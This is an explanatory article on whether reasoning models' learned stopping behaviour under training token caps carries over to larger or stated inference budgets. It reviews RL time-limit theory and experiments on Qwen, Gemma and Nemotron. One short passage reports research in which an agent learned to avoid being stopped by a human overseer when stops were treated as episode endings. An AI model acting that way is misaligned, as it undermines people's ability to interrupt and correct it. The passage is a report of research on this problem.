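# Whether stopping behavior learned under training budgets generalizes to different inference budgets

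## How a reasoning model stops and what a token budget is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. This takes computing time, so developers usually train these models under a limit on how much text they may produce, and some also state a limit in the model's instructions. Users then run the model under other conditions. The limit may be higher or lower than in training, it may go unmentioned, or the stated limit may differ from the real one. Whether the model's way of stopping carries over to these conditions matters to anyone who pays for the text or depends on the model to finish.

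### Tokens and end tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. According to Hugging Face's *Text generation*, a guide to a software library that many researchers use to run open models, this loop ends when the text reaches a preset length or the model produces an end-of-sequence token (the end token, for short). The end token is part of the vocabulary, so the model computes a probability for it at each step. An older version of the guide treats the preset length as a fallback and says that, ideally, the model should learn when to stop.

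Reasoning models use an additional special token to mark the end of their reasoning. The reasoning itself is ordinary text, as the programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 with an example from gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In that example, one special token closes the reasoning, the final answer follows, and a different special token closes the response. A model can therefore fail to stop in two places. It may never close its reasoning, or it may keep writing after its answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a trillion-parameter model, reports the second problem. Under a loose output format, responses grew quickly while the reward did not change. The developers prevented this by requiring the end token right after the answer's closing tag.

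Stopping is a matter of probability at every step. Write h(t) for the probability of the end token at position t. If h depended on position alone, the chance that a response was still running after B tokens would be

[1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(B)].

If h were constant at 1 in 5,000, about 44% of responses would run past 4,096 tokens. At 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% would. Real values vary widely with the problem and with what the model has just written, but the arithmetic shows that a small change in a tiny probability can have a large effect when the probability applies thousands of times.

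Software outside the model enforces the preset length by counting tokens. When the count reaches the limit, the software stops asking for tokens and the response breaks off wherever it is, which is called truncation. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, documentation for programmers who use the company's Claude models, includes a code sample that sends the question "Explain quantum physics" with a limit of 10 tokens. The explanation breaks off after a few words, and the software labels it "max_tokens". If Claude had finished by itself, the label would have been "end_turn". The question does not mention the limit and would be the same if the limit were 10,000, so a model that receives only the question cannot adjust its explanation to fit.

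### Training under a cap

A token limit can affect a model's behavior through training even if nobody tells the model about it. Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can verify. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program checks the final answers and assigns rewards. The training step then makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem.

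The training cap is the maximum number of tokens per attempt. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) used eight attempts per problem and caps between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and gave zero reward to any attempt that hit the cap without an answer. The simplest such rule, given as a formula in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), is a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and the response has at most τ tokens, and 0 otherwise.

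Suppose that two of the eight attempts finish with the right answer and six hit the cap. The training step makes the two finished attempts more probable, including their end tokens, and the six unfinished ones less probable. The model isn't told about the cap, which affects it only through these updates. *PAEC* (2026), a paper on a different aspect of this kind of training, describes an implicit selection pressure against very long responses. With a cap of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of attempts hit it at the start of training, and the share fell as training continued. One would expect this decline if the model was adapting to the cap, but it doesn't show whether responses would stay shorter without the cap.

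Developers accept this side effect mainly to save compute. Zavidnyi and colleagues note that the compute needed for training can grow with the square of the text's length. Before training, one of their models, Qwen3.5-4B, had a median response length of 19,056 tokens on their main set of training problems, and 79% of its responses ran past 8,000 tokens. Each training step required 256 attempts, and a run could take 300 steps. Reinforcement learning also tends to make responses longer as it proceeds, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for a family of length-control methods. *Ring-Zero* documents the growth even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first try. There, a run with a 32,000-token limit produced responses nearly twice as long as a run with a 16,000-token limit, for a marginal gain in reward.

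### Four things called "the budget"

Papers and product manuals use the word "budget" for at least four things.

The training cap belongs to the model's past. By the time anybody uses the model, the cap survives only in whatever effect it had.

A stated budget is a number in the model's input, whether or not anything enforces it. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) added the sentence "Think for N tokens" to every training problem, with a different N each time. In Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the stated budget is a running countdown that the model receives as it works. Anthropic describes this budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap".

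The enforced limit is the point at which the software cuts the model off. The inference budget is the size of that limit when someone tests or uses the model, and "inference" means running a model after training. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the limit on output as a hard cap that Claude never generates past.

An effort setting is a named level, such as low or high, with no token count. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as a behavioral signal, and OpenAI offers a similar setting on GPT-6.2 Astra. For Claude, the software writes the level into the prompt, so the model can react to it, unlike a limit that is enforced without the model being told.

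A single experiment can involve several of these budgets, with different values. Aggarwal and Welleck stated targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens, trained under a maximum of 4,000, and allowed 8,000 in testing. In one test, Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately made the budgets differ by telling the model that it had 4,000 or 16,000 tokens while the software allowed 64,000 in both cases. A claim that a model "respects its budget" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which budget.

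### Three hypotheses

There are three broad accounts of what training under a limit does to a model's stopping.

Under the external-limit hypothesis, training under a cap doesn't change where the model stops on its own. It writes until it has finished, unless the software cuts it off first. Under the fixed-habit hypothesis, training has shifted the model's own stopping point, so it now tends to finish within roughly the length that earned rewards, whatever its current budget. Under the stated-budget hypothesis, the model has learned to adjust the length of its response to the budget stated in the prompt.

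The table shows what each account predicts for response length. "Raised" and "lowered" mean the enforced limit and any stated budget change together. "Removed" means the prompt contains no number and the enforced limit is too high to matter. "Stated falsely" means the number in the prompt changes while the enforced limit stays the same.

| Budget | External limit only | Fixed habit | Rule that depends on the stated budget |
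|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Longer, up to the model's original length, as fewer responses break off | About the same | Longer, following the new number |
| Lowered | Same responses, broken off sooner | Same habit; responses break off if the limit falls below it | Shorter, but still complete |
| Removed | The model's original length | About the same | No firm prediction; some default length |
| Stated falsely | No change | No change | Follows the false number: early stops if it is too low, truncation if it is too high |

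The external-limit and fixed-habit hypotheses are easy to confuse. If a model's responses ran to 3,000 tokens before training and the cap was 8,000, both predict no change when the budget rises to 64,000. Their predictions differ only on problems where the base model (the model before the training under study) would have continued well past the cap, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the base model. Separating a habit from a rule requires changing the stated budget and nothing else. If a model was given the same stated budget throughout training and in the test, the length of its responses cannot show whether it is following the number or ignoring it.

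Some published observations are weaker evidence for a fixed stopping habit than they appear. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) argues that raising the budget beyond a model's training length gives no gain because the model does not generate anything longer. But developers seldom publish the training length, so *Reasoning Cache* estimates it from the length at which the model usually stops. That estimate cannot also serve as evidence that models stop at their training length. Such evidence has to come from experiments in which the researchers set the cap themselves.

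The hypotheses can also each be partly true. A model might have a habitual length and shift it somewhat when the prompt mentions a number. The word "habit" describes behavior and doesn't imply any particular internal mechanism. Zavidnyi and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their behavioral measurements whether a model represents the cap explicitly or whether the shorter attempts that earned rewards have merely shifted its typical length.

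### Two senses of "generalizes"

Saying that stopping behavior generalizes can mean that the model still stops by itself under a new budget, or that it adjusts its stopping to that budget. A model with a fixed stopping habit will still stop by itself if its usual response fits within the new limit, but it doesn't adjust. A model that follows the stated budget can do both, as long as the stated budget matches the actual limit. If a model's responses get longer only because the software no longer interrupts them, the model has not adjusted its stopping, even though a plot of its average response length against the budget would still rise.

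A model may keep the stopping behavior it learned under a token limit after that limit is lifted, and whether people see this as good depends on their goals. People who want systems that reliably finish, instead of running and using resources for as long as the software allows, have reason to welcome it. But if the goal is to gain accuracy by using more computation, known as test-time scaling, the model will seem to be leaving its extra tokens unused.

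A model's learned stopping behavior can be useful on one task and harmful on another. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B under a cap of 8,000 tokens and then tested it with a cap of 64,000. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the trained model finished every response and scored 43.4%, while the base model left 45% of its responses unfinished and scored 44.4%. The trained model also finished every response on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, but it scored 53.7%, compared with 78.3% for the base model. Zavidnyi and colleagues call the effect "neither always good nor always bad", which seems fair, though a reader mainly worried about runaway generation might judge it more favorably.

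### What to measure at each budget

Telling the hypotheses apart requires three measurements at every budget, for both the trained model and the base model: accuracy, response length and the share of responses truncated. Any one of them can mislead on its own. In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B before training scored zero on the AIME problems with a budget of 2,000 tokens. Its responses averaged 2,000 tokens and all of them were truncated, so it never reached an answer. The score alone would suggest that the model could not do the mathematics.

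*GlyphBench* (2026) reports truncation rate and response length alongside accuracy. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, training on its tasks cut the truncation rate on a separate set of generated puzzles from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The trained model's higher accuracy on these puzzles therefore did not come from longer responses.

Scoring rules also differ. *GlyphBench* counts a truncated response as correct if the answer can be found in it, while Zavidnyi and colleagues give truncated responses no credit, so accuracy figures from the two papers are hard to compare at tight budgets, where most of the truncation happens. When the average length sits at the limit and most responses are truncated, we can't use that average to infer where the model would have stopped without the limit.

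## What theory predicts about stopping under a time limit

Reinforcement learning researchers used time limits long before reasoning models existed. Their agents, often simulated robots, train in episodes, and the software usually resets the simulation after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) analyzes how such a limit affects learning, and much of the analysis applies to a language model under a training cap.

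### Hidden time limits

Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the agent's observations contain everything relevant to what happens next. Researchers call this the Markov property, and a hidden time limit violates it. A walking robot can receive the same observation with 200 time steps left as with one, although it can collect far more reward in 200. It has to treat both moments alike, and training gives it conflicting evidence about how much reward to expect.

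Pardo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a tiny game. The agent starts in a safe place where it earns nothing. It can jump at any time for a reward of 1, but it is then trapped and loses 1 on every later step. The episode has a fixed length, so the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can see the time left learns this plan, but the best feasible policy for one that can't is never to jump.

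There are two remedies. If the time limit is part of the real task, the trainer should show the agent the remaining time. In another of the paper's games, a car waits in a slow queue and can overtake at the risk of a crash. An agent that sees the remaining time adapts its risk-taking to the time and distance left, while one that doesn't can learn only a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

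If the limit is only a convenience of training, the trainer should treat a timeout as an interruption instead of an ending. Many agents learn an estimate, v, of the reward still to come from each situation. After a step that earns r and leads to situation s′, the training target for that estimate is

- r, if the task really ended there;
- r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including when the clock ran out (γ is a discount on later reward).

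The second line credits the agent with what it would probably have earned had the episode continued.

The choice of remedy determines what the agent does when the limit is lifted. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for hopping forward. When the robot had a 300-step limit and could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When the trainer treated timeouts as interruptions, a robot trained in 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

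Treating an interruption as an ending is itself a penalty, because the agent loses all later reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows this in a setting where a human expert can stop the agent. When a stop counted as an ending, the agent learned to avoid being stopped even with the added reward set to zero throughout, and its success at the actual task collapsed.

Training in which deliberation takes no time produces the opposite mismatch. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a simple agent choose among five modes of deliberation, with slower modes more accurate. When deliberation took no time in training, the agent chose the slowest mode in about 94% of episodes, and 79% of its tasks timed out once the clock ran. An agent that trained with the clock running chose that mode 21% of the time and never timed out. Both agents received the task's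 urgency as an input, so information about the deadline was not enough without consequences for lateness during training.

### What changes with a language model

In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually determines when an episode ends. A language model ends its own episode by producing an end token, so, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, episode length depends on the policy being trained.

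Treating a timeout as an interruption does not transfer directly to GRPO, which has no estimate of future reward to use in place of a truncated attempt's missing score. Truncated attempts usually receive a score of zero, which treats the timeout as the end of a failed attempt.

Models that are shown their remaining time transfer easily to new budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language models on multi-turn tasks. At every turn, the model was told its total and remaining budget in words, and the software then subtracted what the turn had used. With rewards that penalized going over budget, the models succeeded within budget more often, including at budgets absent from training.

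Pardo and colleagues note that if the time limit never varies during training, an agent needs only the elapsed time, which it can measure for itself. A language model can measure it by its position in its own text. Over many training attempts, it can learn how close each position is to the limit, even if no prompt mentions the limit. The learning problem is then well defined, but its solution is correct only for that limit.

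### A worked example with repeated attempts

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, describe a simplified reasoning model that attempts a problem repeatedly, recognizes a correct answer perfectly and stops when it has one. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability pᵏ. The example below also lets the model make a final guess when it gives up, and this guess is sometimes right.

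Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, that a final guess is right with probability 0.1, and that a guess takes almost no room. The training cap leaves room for four attempts. Under the rule "continue until solved", the model keeps trying until it succeeds or the software cuts it off, and its chance of reward is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590.

Under "guess after the fourth", it makes the same four attempts but then guesses if they have all failed:

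0.590 + 0.410 × 0.1 = 0.631.

Training therefore favors guessing. Guessing sooner, after the third attempt, would bring the total to only 0.539, because a fourth attempt is worth more than a guess. As in the jumping game, the best time to give up is just before the cutoff.

If the limit rises to 16 attempts, "continue until solved" scores 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.972, while "guess after the fourth" stays at 0.631 because it still stops after four attempts. The rule that was better in training is now 34 percentage points worse, though it uses fewer attempts on average (3.0 instead of 4.9). Zavidnyi and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind in real models.

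The result holds only if a guess earns more than a truncated attempt. In Setlur and colleagues' own version, stopping without the answer and running out of actions both earn zero, so giving up has no advantage. They simulated GRPO on that version with a budget of 100 actions, starting from a model that tended strongly to stop. The average length rose from 15 actions to 45, and fell only once the model became likely to pick the right action directly.

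Training makes the tokens in a failed attempt less probable. When a wrong answer finishes within the budget, those tokens include the end token. A truncated attempt has no end token, so training lowers the probability of the tokens that kept it going. The same algorithm can therefore lengthen or shorten responses, depending on whether most failures come from stopping too soon or from reaching the budget. Setlur and colleagues argue that training on hard problems with a short budget mainly improves the model's first guess rather than teaching it to make more attempts.

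The effect of training also depends on how truncated attempts are scored. If the trainer left them out of the update instead of giving them zero, wrong guesses would be the only failures left in the example with room for four, and training would discourage guessing. This comes closer to treating the timeout as an interruption, although truncated attempts still get no credit for what they might have achieved.

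### The identification problem

So far the prompts have not stated the budget. Suppose instead that every training prompt states, truthfully, that there is room for four attempts. The model could then also learn the rule "guess after the last attempt that fits the stated budget". During training, this rule produces the same responses as "guess after the fourth" and earns the same 0.631, so more training of this kind cannot separate the two. They differ only when the stated budget changes. With a stated budget of 16, the new rule scores 0.975, while guessing after the fourth attempt still scores 0.631.

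*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem of underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields where such models behaved very differently from one another in deployment.

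The scores are no longer tied when the number varies. The table gives the scores if half the prompts have a stated and enforced limit with room for four attempts and the other half have one with room for 16.

| Rule | Room for 4 | Room for 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue until solved | 0.590 | 0.972 | 0.781 |
| Guess after the fourth attempt | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| Guess after the last attempt that fits the stated budget | 0.631 | 0.975 | 0.803 |

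Always guessing after the fourth attempt is now clearly the worst choice. But using the number helps only modestly. A model that ignores it and guesses only after the sixteenth attempt averages 0.783, two percentage points below the rule that uses it. A training run could plausibly settle on ignoring the number, especially if the signal is noisy.

Varying the stated budget helps only if it varies independently of the problem. If harder problems always came with larger budgets, a model could use the difficulty to decide when to stop and ignore the budget. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by drawing the budget at random for each task. Even then, training on budgets of four and 16 does not determine what the model should do at eight or 64, because many stopping rules agree at the trained budgets and differ at others.

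A trainer can also vary the limit without telling the model what it is. This prevents the model from learning a stopping habit tuned to one limit, but the model still can't adjust to a limit it doesn't know. In the example, its best option is the compromise worth 0.783. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained models for accuracy over a range of thinking budgets, and they beat ordinary GRPO at every budget tested. A variant trained only for the largest budget did too, so varying the budget cannot fully explain the improvement.

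### End tokens and length before reasoning models

A fixed habit requires a network to track, at least roughly, how much it has written. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, found signs of such tracking in much smaller networks. They trained pairs of networks on the same examples, with an end token for one network and without it for the other, and tested both on sequences longer than any in training. To test whether the networks could continue correctly, regardless of whether they could stop, they blocked the end token and chose the stopping point themselves.

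The simplest task was to close nested brackets correctly in strings about ten times longer than those in training. Networks trained with end tokens scored between 0.60 and 0.68, depending on the depth of nesting, and networks trained without them scored between 0.86 and 0.98. A second task was to translate commands such as "turn left thrice" into sequences of actions, after training on outputs of up to 22 actions. LSTMs, an older type of network, got 18% of the longer sequences right when trained with end tokens and 61% when trained without them. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which got 53% right with end tokens and 58% without.

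Newman and colleagues also examined the LSTMs' internal states. On the bracket task, the states of networks trained with end tokens shifted steadily with position in the sequence but broke down beyond the positions seen in training. On the command task, the states became stuck once the end token was the most probable next token. Newman and colleagues concluded that these networks tied stopping to absolute position, which fails on longer sequences.

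This may not fully carry over to reasoning models. On their most realistic task, German-to-English translation, Newman and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either kind of training. They suggest that natural sentences contain other clues to length, which would make the end token matter less. Their networks also learned from scratch by imitating examples of limited length, whereas a reasoning model first trains extensively on text of many lengths and then learns from rewards. The direction of the error also varies. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews later work, including translation systems that stopped too early and image-captioning models that failed to stop.

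Being able to continue is different from being able to continue usefully, and that lesson probably does carry over. When the researchers blocked the end token on the command task, LSTMs trained with it often repeated their last action or produced irrelevant ones.

### Relative-budget theory

The same cap can be generous for one problem and hopeless for another. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express this as a ratio:

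ξ = H / E[T].

Here H is the token budget and E[T] is the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. In the repeated-attempts example, success takes five attempts on average, so a budget that fits four attempts gives a relative budget of 0.8, and one that fits 16 gives 3.2.

Their main theorem concerns how much experience training needs. It compares the trained model with the best model that stays close to the base model. After n sampled attempts, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's shortfall in reward is at most a constant times

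H × log(|R| / δ) / (c₀ × n),

where |R| is the number of possible reward functions under consideration. The important quantity is c₀, the chance that one of the base model's attempts scores well above its own average. As ξ approaches zero, c₀ vanishes, and the number of attempts needed grows without bound. When the budget is comparable to the average solving time, c₀ stays above a fixed positive level. It also stays positive when the budget is ample, but a companion theorem shows the improvement per round of training shrinking.

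The theorem assumes that the base model can solve every problem considered in a finite average time, and that its solving times spread in proportion to that average, without extreme outliers. It also assumes that the chance of an unusually early solution follows roughly the same curve on every problem and falls off gradually as the time gets shorter. For the middle range, neither success nor failure can be nearly certain, and the solving times of successful attempts must still vary.

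Two features of the setup limit what we can conclude from the theorem about stopping. First, the reward favors brevity. An attempt that solves the problem at token T earns H − T + 1, where H is the token budget, so with a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution at token 400 earns 601 and a solution at token 900 earns 101. Any shortening that the theory predicts therefore cannot be attributed to the cap alone. Wachi and colleagues leave the usual reward of 1 or 0 as an open problem. Second, the mathematical model has no end token, so every attempt runs for H tokens and the reward depends only on when the first correct solution appears.

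Their experiments did use GRPO on real models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy after training was negligible at low relative budgets, rose sharply near 1 and leveled off above about 1.5. These results support the theory as an explanation of when training works, but not of what a model does after the cap is lifted.

The ratio still helps show where a stopping habit could come from. If the budget is far too small for a problem, usually every attempt in a GRPO group scores zero, and the group provides no learning signal. Occasionally, an unusually short solution finishes in time and is rewarded. If the budget is ample, the cap rarely cuts off an attempt. A cap should therefore shape stopping mostly on problems where some attempts finish in time and others do not.

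### Which of several equally rewarded rules a network learns

*RL's Razor* (2025) gives a partial answer with a theorem about rewards of 1 or 0. Under idealized conditions, when several policies earn full reward, a common family of training methods reaches the one closest to the starting model. Closeness means KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions over responses differ. The proof assumes that a well-behaved family of policies includes one that earns full reward every time.

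The theorem seems to favor whichever stopping rule changes the base model least, but it does not solve the identification problem. If all training prompts state the same budget, the fixed habit and the rule that uses the stated number give the same distribution of responses to those prompts. Both are therefore equally far from the base model on those prompts, so the theorem does not predict which one the model will learn.

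The amount of reasoning allowed in training can also affect which solution a model learns. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with a learner that must map each item in a ring to the next but never sees the correct answer for one item. If any function is allowed, the learner can fit all the training items and still be wrong about the missing one. Xue and colleagues then allow only answers produced by applying a single function k times in a row. For a ring of 2,311 items, and for at least three-quarters of the values of k from 2,310 upward, the only solution that fits the training items is also right about the missing one. A training cap might also influence which rule a model learns, but in this proof k is fixed in advance and the learner never decides when to stop.

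A model's response to an unfamiliar stated budget depends on how it treated stated budgets before training, and on how training at one budget changes its behavior at others. A base model that already wrote less when given a small budget might extend that tendency to new budgets, while one that ignored budgets might learn only a stopping habit that still ignores them. None of these theorems predicts how training at one budget affects the others in a real network.

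## Models trained under a fixed, unstated cap and tested with more room

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small open models (Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B) under caps that no prompt mentioned, then tested them with far more room.

### The main experiment

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen under caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the other two models under caps of 1,000 and 2,000. They chose caps low enough that the base models seldom finish a competition problem. They trained each of the six combinations of model and cap with three different random seeds, for a total of 18 runs of 300 steps each.

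Each model wrote three responses to each of 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, under a limit of 65,536 tokens. The researchers calculated the scores at smaller budgets from these same responses, counting a response as wrong if it was longer than the budget. A smaller budget therefore never changed what a model wrote, and a model's score could only rise or stay level as the budget grew.

The table gives averages over the three seeds. Accuracy is in percentage points above or below the base model. Mean lengths are those at the largest budget, which was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the other two.

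| Model and training cap | Accuracy against base, at the cap | Accuracy against base, at the largest budget | Mean length, base | Mean length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27,320 | 4,970 |
| Qwen, 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,320 | 6,220 |
| Gemma, 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma, 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron, 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
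| Nemotron, 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

All 18 runs showed the same reversal, with a gain at low budgets and a deficit at high ones. For each run, the researchers tested both the version that had scored best at the training cap and the version from the last training step. The reversal appeared in both, so it does not come from picking versions that happened to suit the cap. (The paper's introduction gives somewhat larger gains and deficits, which do not match these averages.)

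The base Qwen model scored 1.1% with 4,000 tokens, 38.9% with 16,000 and 78.3% with 64,000. After training under the 4,000-token cap, it scored 35.9%, 47.6% and 48.1% at the same budgets. The trained model was still ahead at four times the training cap, but fell behind somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. All six trained models beat their base models at twice the cap and trailed them at eight times the cap, so a developer who tested only at the cap or at double the cap would have seen only improvement.

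These results contradict the external-limit hypothesis, at least for these models, because Qwen's responses did not return to near their original length once the limit was removed. Early stopping also does not seem to explain all of the loss in accuracy, since forcing the 4,000-token model to continue did not recover it. The experiment cannot test the stated-budget hypothesis because the prompts did not state a budget.

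The fixed-habit hypothesis fits best, but the habit does not reliably stop the model by the training cap. After training under a 4,000-token cap, Qwen averaged almost 5,000 tokens when given more room. Its average length was 3,150 tokens with a budget of 4,000 and 4,370 with a budget of 8,000. The larger budget can lengthen a response by at most 4,000 tokens, so at least 30% of the responses must have run past the cap. Some of these were right, which is why accuracy still rose by 12 points between the cap and the largest budget, compared with 77 points for the base model.

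The learned length also does not keep a fixed ratio to the cap. Doubling the cap nearly doubled the average length for Gemma and Nemotron but raised it by only a quarter for Qwen, whose responses after training with an 8,000-token cap were mostly well below it.

### How often the models stop by themselves

The table gives Qwen's truncation rate, in percent, on the AIME problems, the graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and the LiveCodeBench programming tasks.

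| Test and model | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, base | 100.0 | 95.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| AIME, trained at 4,000 | 22.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| AIME, trained at 8,000 | 75.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Science, base | 95.8 | 67.0 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Science, trained at 4,000 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Science, trained at 8,000 | 54.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
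| Coding, base | 97.1 | 81.5 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| Coding, trained at 4,000 | 44.0 | 22.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Coding, trained at 8,000 | 65.3 | 43.6 | 14.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

These rates appear to come from a single training run for each cap, and they differ somewhat from the three-seed results. The lengths discussed above imply that after training with a 4,000-token cap, at least 30% of AIME responses exceeded that length, not 22%. This difference is small compared with the gap between the trained models and the base model.

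With 16,000 tokens, the base model left two-thirds of its AIME responses unfinished, while the trained models left almost none. The other two models behaved similarly on the AIME. With 4,000 tokens, the software cut off 84% of the base Gemma model's responses and 49% of the base Nemotron model's, but at most 6% of any trained version's. In this sense, the models' stopping generalized very well, because they still finished on their own when the cutoff was much further away than it had ever been in training.

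The learned habit was not perfectly reliable, however. The 1.1% in the second row represents two of 180 responses, which were still unfinished at 64,000 tokens. All the others had ended by 8,000. In the three-seed results, after training at 8,000 tokens, Qwen's average length rose slightly between the budgets of 32,000 and 64,000, although its accuracy did not change. Three of its 540 responses running to the limit would account for the increase. The learned habit makes runaway responses rare but does not rule them out, so anyone deploying such a model would still need an enforced limit.

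Truncation rates also help explain the reversal in accuracy. At 4,000 tokens, the trained model does better largely because it finishes more of its responses. At 64,000 tokens, the base model leaves about 7% of its responses unfinished and gets about 15% wrong, while the model trained at 4,000 tokens finishes nearly all of its responses but gets about half of them wrong. For some uses, a wrong answer is worse than none, because software can detect an unfinished response but usually not a wrong one.

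### Training on puzzles

Mathematics might have been a special case, so Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the training with 15,000 puzzles whose solutions a program can check, produced by 104 automatic generators. During training, they capped Qwen at 4,000 tokens and the other two models at 2,000, and they again tested on AIME problems.

After training on puzzles, Qwen scored 31.1 points above its base model on competition mathematics at the cap but 25.0 points below it at 64,000 tokens, much as it had after training on mathematics. Gemma scored 21.7 points above its base model at its cap and 15.0 points below it at 16,000 tokens. The stopping behavior learned on puzzles therefore carried over to competition mathematics, which this training did not include.

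Nemotron's results were less favorable. Training raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points at the cap and left it 10.6 points behind its base model at 16,000 tokens. The cap also constrained Nemotron less than the other models. Its accuracy roughly doubled, from 23.9% with 2,000 tokens to 49.4% with 8,000, before leveling off. Each model trained on the puzzles only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

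### Science questions and coding

The models trained on mathematics lost much less on the science and coding tests. At the largest budgets, Qwen's 4,000-token version was about 9 points behind the base model on both tests, compared with 30 on the AIME. Its 8,000-token version was 2.2 points behind on science and 1.0 on coding. Gemma lost about 1 point on science under either cap, and between 5 and 8 on coding. Nemotron beat its base model on science by 1.0 point after training at 1,000 tokens and by 4.0 after training at 2,000, but trailed it on coding by 9.0 and 4.2 points.

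The smaller of these differences could easily be chance. Each rests on a single training run and on 594 responses for science or 525 for coding, so one percentage point is only five or six responses. Still, the losses are consistently smaller than on the AIME, and they usually shrink when the cap is larger.

Shorter responses can be an advantage on these tests. Training with an 8,000-token cap cut Qwen's average response from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on science and from 38,320 to 8,310 on coding. On coding, the trained model had almost the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less extended reasoning, so the base model sometimes reasons for longer than is useful. That is plausible, but the base model left so many coding responses unfinished at 64,000 tokens that it might score higher on coding with unlimited room.

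After training at 4,000 tokens, Qwen evidently still adjusts its length to the task, though training has made it briefer on each. The share of responses running past 4,000 tokens was 5% on science, 22% on the AIME and 44% on coding. If Qwen had learned to stop near a particular token position, these shares should be roughly equal. The older LSTM networks that Newman, Hewitt and colleagues studied, by contrast, seemed to tie stopping to absolute position.

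Nemotron shows the same pattern more strongly. After training on mathematics under a cap of 1,000 tokens, it finished 94% of its AIME responses within 2,000. On science questions, more than a quarter of its responses ran past 4,000. On coding, 29% were still unfinished at 16,000 tokens, not far below the base model's 36%, and accuracy rose from 21.3% with 1,000 tokens to 42.9% with 64,000. The mathematics cap therefore had only a modest effect on when the model stopped writing code, and the model largely kept its ability to use more tokens on coding. A developer cannot assume that stopping behavior learned on one kind of task will hold equally well on another.

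These results all have limits. Only the mathematics training tested on AIME used three seeds. The models are small, with four to five billion active parameters by the researchers' description, and most of the tests are in mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs all used GRPO or close variants of it. Zavidnyi and colleagues expect other algorithms to produce similar effects, because every algorithm has to assign some score to truncated attempts, but they have not tested this.

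### A survey of published models

In 2025, Setlur and colleagues tested somewhat larger models, running ten open reasoning models on that year's AIME problems with 16 responses per problem. Six of the models had about 1.5 billion parameters, two had 7 billion, and two had 32 billion. As in the experiment above, each model generated its responses under a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and the researchers then truncated them to find the score at smaller budgets.

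Accuracy rose with the budget for nine of the ten models, but generally leveled off by 16,000 tokens, and doubling the budget to 32,000 brought only minor gains. Setlur and colleagues estimate that 32,000 tokens was 1.5 to 2 times the length these models were trained at. They conclude that most existing reasoning models do not make good use of larger budgets than they had in training.

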